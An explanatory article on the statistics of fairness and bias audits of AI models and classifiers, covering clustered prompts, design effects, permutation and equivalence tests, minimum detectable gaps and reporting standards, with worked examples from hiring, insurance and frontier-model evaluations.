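Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models 120 questions five times each, such as who is the best estate agent in a particular city, and recorded whether each answer named an individual. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini under three sets of instructions. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user. Each observation in Temkit's study is the change in a model's verdict on one of 63 items after a particular kind of conversation.

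| Study | Observations per prompt or item | Intraclass correlation | Observations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin | 20 | 0.258 | 2,400 | 407 |
| Keough | about 25 | 0.171 | 8,830 | about 1,716 |
| Temkit | about 133 | 0.066 | 8,387 | about 870 |

Temkit's correlation is the smallest, but it causes the largest loss because each item appears so often. An auditor therefore can't dismiss a correlation of 0.07 without checking the cluster size.

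Borrowing a correlation from another study, or even from another part of the same study, is also risky. In Żatuchin's data, with 20 answers per question, the design effect was 2.3 for questions about Poland and 8.9 for questions about the Baltic countries, which correspond to correlations of about 0.07 and 0.41. A pilot with a few dozen of the auditor's own templates gives a better estimate.

The auditor should calculate the correlation within each group and then combine the results. If each template belongs to one group, ignoring the groups means counting the gap between them as variation between templates. In one of Żatuchin's comparisons, this mistake raised the design effect from 3.8 to 5.4, which would have made a real gap harder to detect.

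Repeated runs are the most extreme case. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three different prompts. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, even among items with the same correct verdict. Ten ratings were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. By the formula, unlimited ratings would be worth at most two independent ones on that dataset, and at most 3.13 in any setting they tested. A model that misjudged an item usually made the same mistake on the next run.

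Repeated runs reduce the random part of the variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

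Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't solve this. A chatbot that refuses a prompt 60% of the time may then refuse it every time, so the differences between prompts grow. In Miller's example, the variance of the average at temperature zero is no lower than with one run per question at the normal setting. It is also three times the minimum that repeated runs could reach.

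Using several models as judges has the same limitation if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. An average correlation of 0.44 between the judges' errors is enough to produce that result.

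### When each template appears in both groups

The chatbot's auditor can avoid most of this loss by using every template for both groups. For example, 25 of each template's 50 prompts could include a name common in group A, and the other 25 a name common in group B. If a template causes many refusals, it does so for both groups, so its effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's refusal rate from the other's.

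The variance of the gap then has two parts:

variance of the gap = (variance of the gap between templates)/(number of templates) + 4 × (variance within a template and group)/(number of prompts)

The first part is zero if the gap is the same in every template. But the chatbot might treat the groups equally in questions about deadlines and differently in questions about money, and then the number of templates limits the precision again. Here are the results for 2,000 prompts from 40 templates, with an overall refusal rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.25:

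| Design | Standard error of the gap | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each template in one group | 0.081 | 0.23 |
| Both groups, same gap in every template | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| Both groups, gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| Both groups, gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 | 0.037 | 0.10 |

Even 2,000 independent prompts would give a standard error of 0.022, which is larger than the one in the second row. If the auditor divided that row's sample size by 13.25, the correction would go, in Żatuchin's words, "in the wrong direction".

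An auditor needs about 10,900 prompts from 40 templates, or about 3,400 from 100 templates, to detect an average gap of 0.05 when the gap varies across templates with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 31 templates or fewer, no number of prompts is enough.

The same reasoning applies when an audit compares models. Every model in Żatuchin's study answered every question, so he used the design effect to compare categories of question but not to compare models. Keough warns that ignoring the shared prompts made his standard errors about 2.3 times too small. That factor is right for an average over all the answers, but too large for comparisons between Gemini versions, which all answered the same 350 prompts. When Keough compared the three generations prompt by prompt, the difference was still highly significant (p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵³).

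Names are also clusters, and using every template in both groups doesn't solve this problem. Each name belongs to only one group, and a model may respond to a name for reasons unrelated to that group, such as how old-fashioned it is. Suppose refusal rates vary between names in the same group with a standard deviation of 0.05. With two names per group, this variation alone gives the gap between groups a standard error of 0.05, so the auditor couldn't reliably detect a gap below 0.14 however many templates there are. With 25 names per group, that standard error falls to 0.014.

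### Which labels to shuffle

A permutation test has to shuffle the data in the same units the auditor used to assign the groups. If each template belongs to one group, all of its prompts must move together, just as the knowledge-tracing audit moved all of a student's answers together. The number of templates then limits how small the p-value can be. With three templates in each group, there are 20 ways to assign them. Swapping the two groups in the real assignment gives an equally large gap, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four in each group, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

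If every template appears in both groups, the auditor shuffles the group labels inside each template. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts tests the hypothesis that the group makes no difference in any template, which is too strict for an auditor who cares only about the average gap. If gaps vary between templates with a standard deviation of 0.20 but average zero, as in the last row of the table above, this test would give a significant result about 30% of the time.

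When gaps vary like this, the auditor should make one swap decision per template:

1. Calculate the gap between the groups in each template.
2. Toss a coin for each template. On heads, swap all of its group labels, which reverses the sign of its gap.
3. Average the gaps over the templates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

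The p-value comes from the same formula as before. With five templates, there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps. The real pattern and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, and the test can't reach significance at the 5% level however large and consistent the gaps are. A single test needs at least six templates, and a Bonferroni correction for 44 tests raises the minimum to 11.

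Żatuchin's comparison of languages shows how much the p-value depends on the unit of analysis. Nine of the English questions had an exact translation into the local language. The models named an individual in 66 of 180 answers to the English versions and 28 of 180 answers to the translations. A test that treats all 360 answers as independent gives p = 0.0000073, but a permutation test that swaps the languages within the nine pairs gives p = 0.095. The gap of 21 percentage points is large, but nine questions are too few to rule out chance.

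To compare models, Żatuchin shuffled individual answers within each question, although each model gave five of the 20 answers. This tests whether the models behave identically on every question. Moving each model's five answers together would be safer but would hardly matter for his largest gap, between 38.0% for Grok 4.5 and 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash over 120 questions.

Matched pairs can themselves form clusters. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether loaded assumptions or loaded wording, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", change the political position that a model expresses. It compared paired versions in 23 combinations of topic and country, and all 40 comparisons were significant. But these combinations cover only ten topics, and the same topic may produce similar gaps in several countries. When the paper allowed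 for this, 38 comparisons remained significant. The two that didn't were among the smaller effects, at 0.34 and 0.37 points on a five-point scale.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

An auditor who wants a confidence interval as well as a p-value can use a clustered standard error. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller introduced it to language model evaluations. For an average over n observations, it works like this:

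1. Subtract the overall average from every observation.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by n.

Suppose four templates supply five prompts each, and the chatbot refuses 0, 1, 4 and 5 prompts from the respective templates. The overall refusal rate is 10/20 = 0.5, so the expected count per template is 2.5. Subtracting 2.5 from each count gives cluster totals of −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, whose squares sum to 17. The clustered standard error is √17/20 = 0.21, compared with 0.11 if the 20 prompts were independent. When observations within a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel in step 2, and the two standard errors are close.

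Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has each maths question in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2.

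The method also works for templates that appear in both groups. When the numbers of prompts are equal, the auditor calculates the gap between groups for each template and uses these gaps as the observations. The subtraction cancels template difficulty, and the standard error reflects any variation in the gaps.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. In the example with four templates, the usual correction multiplies the sum of squares by 4/3, which raises the standard error to 0.24. The auditor should also replace the cut-off of 1.96 with one from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, which gives 3.18 for four clusters.

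Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured how much these corrections matter when one person writes several texts. Her simulated classifier was right 90% of the time on average, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With 5 to 50 authors and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true accuracy about 65% of the time. For 20 authors, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%.

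The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The auditor draws authors or templates with replacement, keeps all of their texts, and recalculates the gap each time. Resampling individual texts instead makes the interval for the gap too narrow, by roughly a third for the citation patterns in Żatuchin's study. In Temkit's content moderation task, an ordinary test found a shift in verdicts with a p-value below 0.0000001, but when Temkit resampled the 21 items, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.23 to 0.01, which includes zero.

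The cluster bootstrap is also unreliable with few clusters. With about 30 texts per author, its intervals never reached 95% coverage in Anglin's simulations, and with fewer than 20 authors they contained the true accuracy less than 90% of the time. A hierarchical bootstrap, which draws authors first and then redraws texts within each author, worked better. Anglin also added one imaginary author with one right and one wrong classification, which keeps the interval from collapsing when the classifier is nearly always right. With 20 authors, the intervals from this version contained the true accuracy 94.7% of the time. With only about three texts per author, they were too conservative, and the cluster bootstrap with the same imaginary author was the better choice.

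### AUC with several texts per author

Anglin defines the AUC but doesn't simulate intervals for it. Her simulations cover the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and proportions such as accuracy and recall (the true positive rate). The rates in a rate gap are also proportions, so the simulations apply directly to each of them. Only an author's positive texts count towards a true positive rate, so the relevant cluster size is the number of positive texts per author.

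For the AUC, the auditor can combine clustering with the DeLong method. Suppose students submitted several placement essays each, and an essay is positive if it deserves at least a 4. As before, the auditor calculates the share of each essay's pairs that the model ranks correctly, and then adds these shares up by author:

author's contribution = sum of (share − AUC) over the author's positives / number of positives + sum of (share − AUC) over the author's negatives / number of negatives

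V = (sum of the squared contributions) × (number of authors)/(number of authors − 1)

The numbers of positives and negatives are totals for the whole group. If each author belongs to one group, the auditor calculates V separately for each group and studentizes the AUC difference as with independent cases. The permutation test then shuffles whole authors, which rules out shuffling within each outcome, so studentizing is especially useful. But DiCiccio and colleagues' proof covers independent cases, so an auditor with few authors should first check the test on simulated data with equal AUCs.

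If each template appears in both groups, the auditor subtracts group B's contribution from group A's within each template before squaring. The corresponding permutation test swaps all of a template's group labels together and recalculates both AUCs.

A design effect calculated for accuracy or refusals can be badly wrong for the AUC. If a model scores all of one author's essays too high, that author's positive essays outscore more of the other authors' negatives, which raises the AUC, but the negative essays also outscore more of the other authors' positives, which lowers it. These effects largely cancel when the author has both kinds of essay.

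Suppose scores are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.80, every author wrote 50 texts, and author-level shifts account for a quarter of the variance in scores among texts with the same outcome. The design effect is about 12 if each author wrote only positive or only negative texts, and about 1.2 if every author wrote 25 of each. Placement essays would probably fall nearer the first case, because most of a strong writer's essays deserve at least a 4. Including both outcomes for each author cancels only shifts in that author's scores. It does not remove the variation that arises if the model separates good essays from bad ones better for some authors than for others.

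The auditor can estimate the design effect for the AUC from a pilot by dividing the clustered V by the ordinary one. When the total number of texts is fixed, drawing them from more authors usually makes the estimate more precise. Anglin calculates that with 400 texts, an accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points to each side if each author wrote 10 texts, and 9.3 points if each wrote 50.

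### What more prompts from the same templates cannot show

More prompts from the same 40 templates give a more precise estimate of how the chatbot treats the two groups in those 40 situations. Whether that is enough depends on how students will use the chatbot. Anglin asks whether the texts in a study are all the texts the classifier will be used on or only a sample of them. If students can only choose from a menu of 40 fixed questions, the templates are the whole population and variation between them adds no uncertainty. If students can type anything, the templates are a small sample of what they might ask.

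Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating a sample of test materials as if it were everything of interest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to studies that take one answer as representative of a prompt. An audit that takes 40 templates as representative of all student questions makes a similar mistake. The choice of materials can matter more than the choice of model. In Temkit's study, differences between the 63 items accounted for 6.6% of the variation in the results, while differences between the twelve models accounted for 2.6%.

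Writing more templates helps only if they are really different. Keough wrote ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had Anthropic's Claude generate the rest of the 350. Prompts generated from the same samples may resemble one another, so even 1,716 could overstate the effective sample size. The intraclass correlation also can't reveal something missing from every prompt, such as any mention of a disability, because it measures only differences between the prompts the auditor has.

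A college with a budget for 2,000 prompts could instead draw 400 questions at random from its chatbot's logs, remove personal details, and make five prompts from each. If the correlation is 0.25 and all the prompts from a question belong to the same group, the sample would be equivalent to 1,000 independent prompts instead of 151, and the results would apply to the questions students actually ask.

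## Judging whether an audit was large enough

The confidence interval for the gap shows which of three verdicts a finished audit supports: the gap is beyond the tolerance, the gap is within the tolerance, or the audit is inconclusive. An audit that was too small is nearly always inconclusive.

### A reading rule with three verdicts

Suppose the college decides in advance that it can accept an AUC difference of up to 0.05 in either direction. The gap is beyond the tolerance if the whole 95% interval lies outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05, and within the tolerance if the whole interval lies inside it. If only part of the interval lies inside the range, the audit is inconclusive.

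| Observed gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.17 | no | inconclusive |
| 0.005 | 0.006 | −0.007 to 0.017 | no | within tolerance |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.008 to 0.032 | yes | within tolerance |
| 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.03 to 0.09 | yes | inconclusive |
| 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.06 to 0.12 | yes | beyond tolerance |

The colleges in the top two rows could both report "no significant difference" with p = 0.4. The other three gaps are all significant, but each gets a different verdict because significance shows only that a gap isn't zero.

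Statisticians call the test behind the "within tolerance" verdict an equivalence test. Unlike an ordinary test, it starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, so the auditor has to show that the model is acceptable. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of 0.05 or more and one to rule out a gap of −0.05 or less. The second college passes both easily, since its observed gap is 7.5 standard errors below the upper limit and about 9 above the lower one. The first college's observed gap is exactly at the upper limit, so it has no evidence at all against a gap of 0.05. (By custom each one-sided test uses a 5% level, which corresponds to a 90% interval. The 95% interval is a little stricter.)

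Showing that a gap is within the tolerance takes more cases than detecting a gap as large as the tolerance. If there is no true gap, 80% power requires a tolerance of 3.24 standard errors instead of 2.80, because the whole interval has to fall between an upper and a lower limit. For balanced data and an AUC of 0.80 in both groups, that means about 3,300 cases. If the true gap is 0.02, which the college would accept, the audit needs about 7,100 cases because the estimate will usually be closer to one limit.

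Some audits can't support this verdict, whatever their results. The first college's interval is 0.24 wide and its tolerance range is 0.10 wide, so the interval couldn't fit inside the range even if the observed gap were zero.

### Certificates that reward small samples

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose a faster way to calculate intervals for gaps in many groups. Their method finds the weights on the observed cases that best fit each possible gap, so it needs neither a variance formula nor the bootstrap. But they issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the interval contains zero, which makes a certificate easier to get with less data. Under a rule like this, a model with a true AUC of 0.80 for one group and 0.70 for the other would get a certificate in about 64% of balanced audits with 240 cases, but in only about 9% of those with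 1,000.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a later paper with two of the same lead authors, tests the gap against a tolerance instead of zero. It separates formal certification of a violation, where a false accusation is a serious error, from early screening, where missing a gap is worse than raising an extra warning. To certify a violation, the auditor calculates a lower limit for the gap and checks that it is above the tolerance. Because the auditor must specify in advance which direction would be harmful, the limit is only about 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, instead of 1.96.

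If the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, this method wrongly certifies a violation in about 5% of large audits. If the true gap is smaller, the error rate falls towards zero as the audit grows. The paper's screening tests catch more violations but produce more false alarms near the tolerance. This trade-off is sensible if a warning only leads to a closer look. But a model that triggers neither kind of alarm hasn't passed an equivalence test, because a lower limit can't show how large the gap might be.

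### The dropout data and the case for intervals

Choi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of their 3,630 students to predict who would graduate, using seven inputs such as admission grade, scholarship status and parents' jobs. The AUC difference between women and men was 0.032, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. With a tolerance of 0.05, the audit is inconclusive because the interval includes differences both below and above that limit.

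The audit also compared false positive rates. A false positive here is a student who dropped out after the model predicted they would graduate. The model made this mistake for 67.9% of the women who dropped out and 61.6% of the men. The gap of 6.3 percentage points has an interval from −2.8 to 15.3, so the audit can't rule out that the model misses a much larger share of the women who need help than of the men.

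Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values mainly because minority groups are often so small that even a large gap isn't significant. They are less careful when they suggest that a wide interval containing zero might lead one to "cautiously interpret the model as fair". The interval for the gap in false positive rates includes zero, but it also includes 15 points, and the data give no reason to favor zero.

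Their AUC interval is also too narrow for an audit on unseen students. They held out about 1,089 students (30%) for testing, but each of their 10,000 bootstrap resamples contained 3,630 students from the full dataset, including the training cases. The interval's width is consistent with this, since the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a half-width of about 0.036 for 3,630 students, and theirs is 0.037. The held-out students alone would give an interval from about −0.034 to 0.098. The interval for false positive rates, which they calculated with a formula, does have the width expected from the held-out students.

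Resampling the training cases can also distort the gap itself. The distortion is probably small with only seven inputs and about 2,500 training students, but it could be serious for a more flexible model. The narrower interval can also change the audit's conclusion. If the college had set its tolerance at 0.07, the published interval would just fit within it, but the interval for the held-out students would not.

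Bootstrap intervals for ABROCA can't replace the permutation test that Borchers proposes, because they almost never include zero. Intervals can still help judge whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. The true ABROCA is never smaller than the true AUC difference, so if the interval for the AUC difference lies wholly beyond the tolerance, ABROCA exceeds it too. Resampling pushes ABROCA upwards, so a bootstrap interval for ABROCA that ends below the tolerance is fairly cautious evidence that the gap is within it.

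### Why observed power only restates the p-value

After a nonsignificant result, it's tempting to calculate the audit's power by treating the observed gap as the true one. This "observed power" looks like new information about whether the audit was large enough, but it depends only on the p-value. For a 5% test, it is almost exactly

observed power = probability that a standard normal value is below (|z| − 1.96)

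where z is the observed gap divided by its standard error. The p-value is calculated from the same z, so each p-value has its own observed power:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6% |
| 0.40 | 13% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 80% |

Every nonsignificant result has an observed power below about 50%, so judging by observed power would make every such audit look too small. The two colleges with p = 0.4 both have an observed power of 13%, although one tested 240 students and the other 22,000. To tell them apart, the auditor has to calculate power for a gap chosen without looking at the result. For a true gap of 0.05, the audit of 240 students has 13% power and the audit of 22,000 has over 99%.

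The benchmark in *KAISEN* comes close to the same mistake. For each of the 15 characteristics that define its groups of synthetic patients, it divides the observed gap by the minimum detectable gap:

R = observed gap / (2.80 × standard error)

R is roughly the test statistic divided by 2.8, so a value below 1 means little more than that the p-value is above 0.005. *KAISEN* calls such comparisons "underpowered for its own observed effect", a label that applies to 12 of the 15 characteristics. But seven of those 12 had a significant gap in all 16 of the benchmark's diseases. One of the seven was disability, which had an average gap of 0.095 and a listed minimum detectable gap of 0.17.

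R can be so far off because *KAISEN*'s standard error is rough. It assumes that both groups are as small as the smallest one and that both have a true positive rate of 30%, while the actual tests pool patients from three simulated cohorts. As expected, R predicts significance better than the raw gap does, because R is close to a rescaled test statistic.

The minimum detectable gap is more useful on its own. For age, the gap averaged 0.113 and wasn't significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable gap was 0.33. *KAISEN* rightly concludes that the audit doesn't show that the models treat age groups equally. An auditor would reach the same conclusion without the observed gap, because 0.33 is larger than any reasonable tolerance.

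A significant gap from a small audit can also be exaggerated. At the first college, an observed gap must be at least about 0.12 to reach significance, so if the true gap is 0.05, any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice that size.

### How large audits in education are

A test set of 2,000 students, which Borchers gives as the usual upper end in higher education, can at best detect an AUC difference of about 0.06. Even if the model is fair, with a true AUC of 0.80 in both groups, a balanced audit of this size would be inconclusive about 57% of the time when the tolerated difference is 0.05.

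Real groups are usually much less balanced. In the dropout data, the held-out students included about 375 men, and the minimum detectable AUC difference was about 0.095. Choi and colleagues also discuss a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues, which concluded that a model for detecting how students regulate their own learning worked "somewhat" better for Hispanic students than for white students, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Only 18 of the 72 students were Hispanic. If each student had supplied one case and half of the cases were positive, comparing those 18 with all the others could reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 or more. Several cases per student would lower this figure, but by less than the same number of cases from different students would.

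The audit by Zambrano and colleagues included four Native American students. If each student contributed one case and two of the four cases were positive, there would be only four pairs of positive and negative cases to compare. Without ties, the AUC could then only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. No method of analysis can draw a useful conclusion from so few cases.

Some audits in education are large, such as the knowledge-tracing audit on the Eedi data, which detected a gender gap of only 0.004. Borchers's warning about low power applies best to audits of a single college or course, and to small minority groups in almost all audits.

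### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit by an independent auditor when employers use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The city's rules, which it adopted in 2023, base the audit on an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median of the whole sample. The rules require these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The calculation doesn't use true outcomes, so it can't show whether a tool predicts job performance equally well for different groups.

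The rules set no minimum number of applicants and don't require confidence intervals. They let an employer rely on test data if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but don't define how much is enough. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary explains why and gives the category's size and selection rate.

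A category's percentage of the applicants is a poor guide to how precisely its selection rate can be estimated. An auditor with 100,000 applicants may leave out a category of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate, but an auditor with 1,000 applicants has to include a category of 20. Suppose 6 of those 20 people are selected (30%), compared with 200 of 500 (40%) in the category with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths mark that US employment law has long used as a rule of thumb, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.48. Selecting one more person from the small category would have raised the ratio to 0.875, above the mark.

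The size an audit needs also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. These are the numbers needed to detect a true impact ratio of 0.8 with 80% power, for a category with 2% of applicants and a comparison category with half of them:

| Selection rates | Applicants in the small category | Total applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 32% | about 280 | about 14,000 |
| 5% and 4% | about 3,200 | about 158,000 |

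Comparing every category with the most selected one can also mislead, because a small category may have the highest rate by chance. Suppose a tool selects 40% of every category in the long run, and six of the categories have 20 applicants each. The highest rate among those six will typically be about 54%. A large category with a rate of 40% then has an impact ratio of 0.74, even though the long-run rates are equal. An auditor could avoid this by also reporting each category's ratio to a large category chosen in advance, with an interval.

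### A company's audit of its own insurance software

US health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Anterior makes software that reads the patient's records and either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane audited this software on 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed, in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). All three authors work for Anterior, so the company chose the measure, the tolerance and the cases for an audit of its own product.

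The audit compares error rates instead of approval rates, because patients of different ages or sexes may have different medical needs. An error is any case where the software and the nurse disagreed. Selvaraj and colleagues use the three-verdict rule with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Each of their intervals is for the first group's error rate minus the second's, and the last column below is derived from the widths of these intervals.

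| Groups | Error rates | 95% interval, points | Minimum detectable gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,961 women, 2,544 men | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2,241 aged 22–50, 4,545 older | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 358 lower-income, 1,571 higher-income | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 164 non-white, 757 white | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 | 6.1 |

(The income groups are a rough guess from the type of insurance.)

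The audit was clearly large enough for sex and age. For race, the interval also lies within the tolerance, so by the rule the result should be conclusive. Selvaraj and colleagues call it inconclusive, partly because the audit had only 51% power to detect a gap of 5 points. They chose the 5 points in advance, so this isn't observed power. Still, low power is a weak reason to discount an interval that fits within the tolerance, because the interval's width already reflects the small sample.

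Their other reason is better. Insurers have different guidelines for different treatments, and some guidelines produce more errors than others. When Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic, all three intervals for race extended beyond 5 points, including one from −4.7 to 5.5. All three were wider than the 10-point tolerance range, so none could have fitted inside it, wherever it was centred.

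Even the unadjusted result is fragile. The rates imply about 11 errors among the 164 non-white patients and 55 among the 757 white patients. With so few errors, the ordinary interval is unreliable, and the Newcombe method that Choi and colleagues recommend for rates is safer. It works like this:

1. Calculate a separate interval for each group's rate with Wilson's formula, which doesn't have to be symmetric. This gives 3.8% to 11.6% for non-white patients and 5.6% to 9.3% for white patients.
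2. For the upper limit of the gap, take the distance from the first group's rate up to its upper limit (4.9 points) and from the second group's rate down to its lower limit (1.6 points). Square both, add them and take the square root, which gives 5.2.
3. Add this to the observed gap of −0.6, for an upper limit of 4.6 points.
4. Do the same with the opposite limits to get the lower limit, which is −4.1 points.

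The interval still fits inside the tolerance, but one more error among the non-white patients would raise its upper limit to about 5.3, so the right verdict is "inconclusive".

The 5-point tolerance is wide relative to the software's overall error rate of about 6%. Under it, error rates of 6% in one group and 11% in another would be acceptable. The results for sex and age would hold even with a tolerance of 2 points, because their intervals would still fit inside it, but the result for income holds only with a tolerance of about 3 points or more.

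Combining both kinds of mistake into one error rate could also hide a gap between groups. A wrong approval usually benefits the patient, while an unnecessary referral to a reviewer delays the decision. If one group had 5% wrong approvals and 1% unnecessary referrals, and another had the reverse, both would have an error rate of 6%. The two mistakes had similar totals, 230 and 203, but the audit doesn't compare them separately by group. Race was also missing for 87% of the cases, and the patients whose records mention it may not be typical. Selvaraj and colleagues write that independent audits will be essential, and those audits should check for problems like these.

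### Bias evaluations of frontier models

AI companies publish bias evaluations of their language models, often in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A system card from Anthropic, for example, has sections on political even-handedness and on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test for social stereotypes. Political evaluations compare how a model treats different views rather than how accurate it is for different groups of people, so they can't replace the audits described above. But the same arithmetic gives how small a difference between models they can detect.

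Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models with thousands of prompts, in pairs that ask for help from opposing political positions. According to Fortune (2025), the share of even-handed results was 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. If every pair counts as either even-handed or not, and the pairs are independent, telling two of these models apart with 80% power takes:

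| Scores | Pairs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 66% and 89% | about 50 |
| 89% and 94% | about 480 |
| 94% and 97% | about 750 |
| 96% and 97% | about 5,300 |

A test with thousands of prompts can easily show that Llama 4 scored lower than the others, but the order of the top two models could well be due to chance. The sample size actually needed may be smaller, because all the models can answer the same prompt pairs, or larger, because pairs on the same topic tend to give similar results.

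The scores also depend on the grader, which was a Claude model. As a check, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports results with GPT-5 as the grader on 250 prompts. Even 250 independent pairs would leave a score of 94% uncertain by about plus or minus 3 points, which is too imprecise to check the order of the leading models. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that didn't engage with the request, and more prompts would not resolve a disagreement about what counts as even-handed.

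OpenAI's evaluation of political bias used 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. If the results are independent and yes-or-no, 500 prompts per model are enough to detect a difference of about 9 points between two models when the rates are near 50%, and a smaller difference when bias is rare. That is enough to find a large change between model versions. But if a company split the same 500 prompts equally between two demographic groups to compare refusals, the smallest gap it could detect at rates near 50% would be about 13 points.

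### What an audit report must state

Readers can't tell from a confidence interval whether an auditor ran several analyses and published only the best one. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four kinds of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap between men and women in favourable predictions. They repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of about 20 points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. On its best split, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company could have made logistic regression look like the fairest model by reporting only that split.

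Black and colleagues recommend registering fairness tests in advance and documenting every analysis. A report that lets readers judge whether the audit was large enough should state:

- **the plan:** which gap the auditor tested, the tolerance and the reasons for it, and when the auditor fixed them
- **the cases:** the number of positives and negatives in each group, how many people or templates they came from, and whether the model had seen any of them in training
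- **the group labels:** where they came from and how many cases had none
- **the result:** each group's own figure, the gap with its sign, a 95% interval and the method used to calculate it, plus a permutation p-value for ABROCA
- **the verdict:** beyond tolerance, within tolerance or inconclusive, for every group, including those too small to test
- **the minimum detectable gap:** calculated from the standard error, never from the observed gap
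- **the other analyses:** how many groups, measures, thresholds and model versions the auditor tried, and any correction for multiple tests
- **the auditor:** who carried out the audit, who paid for it, and who could change the report before publication
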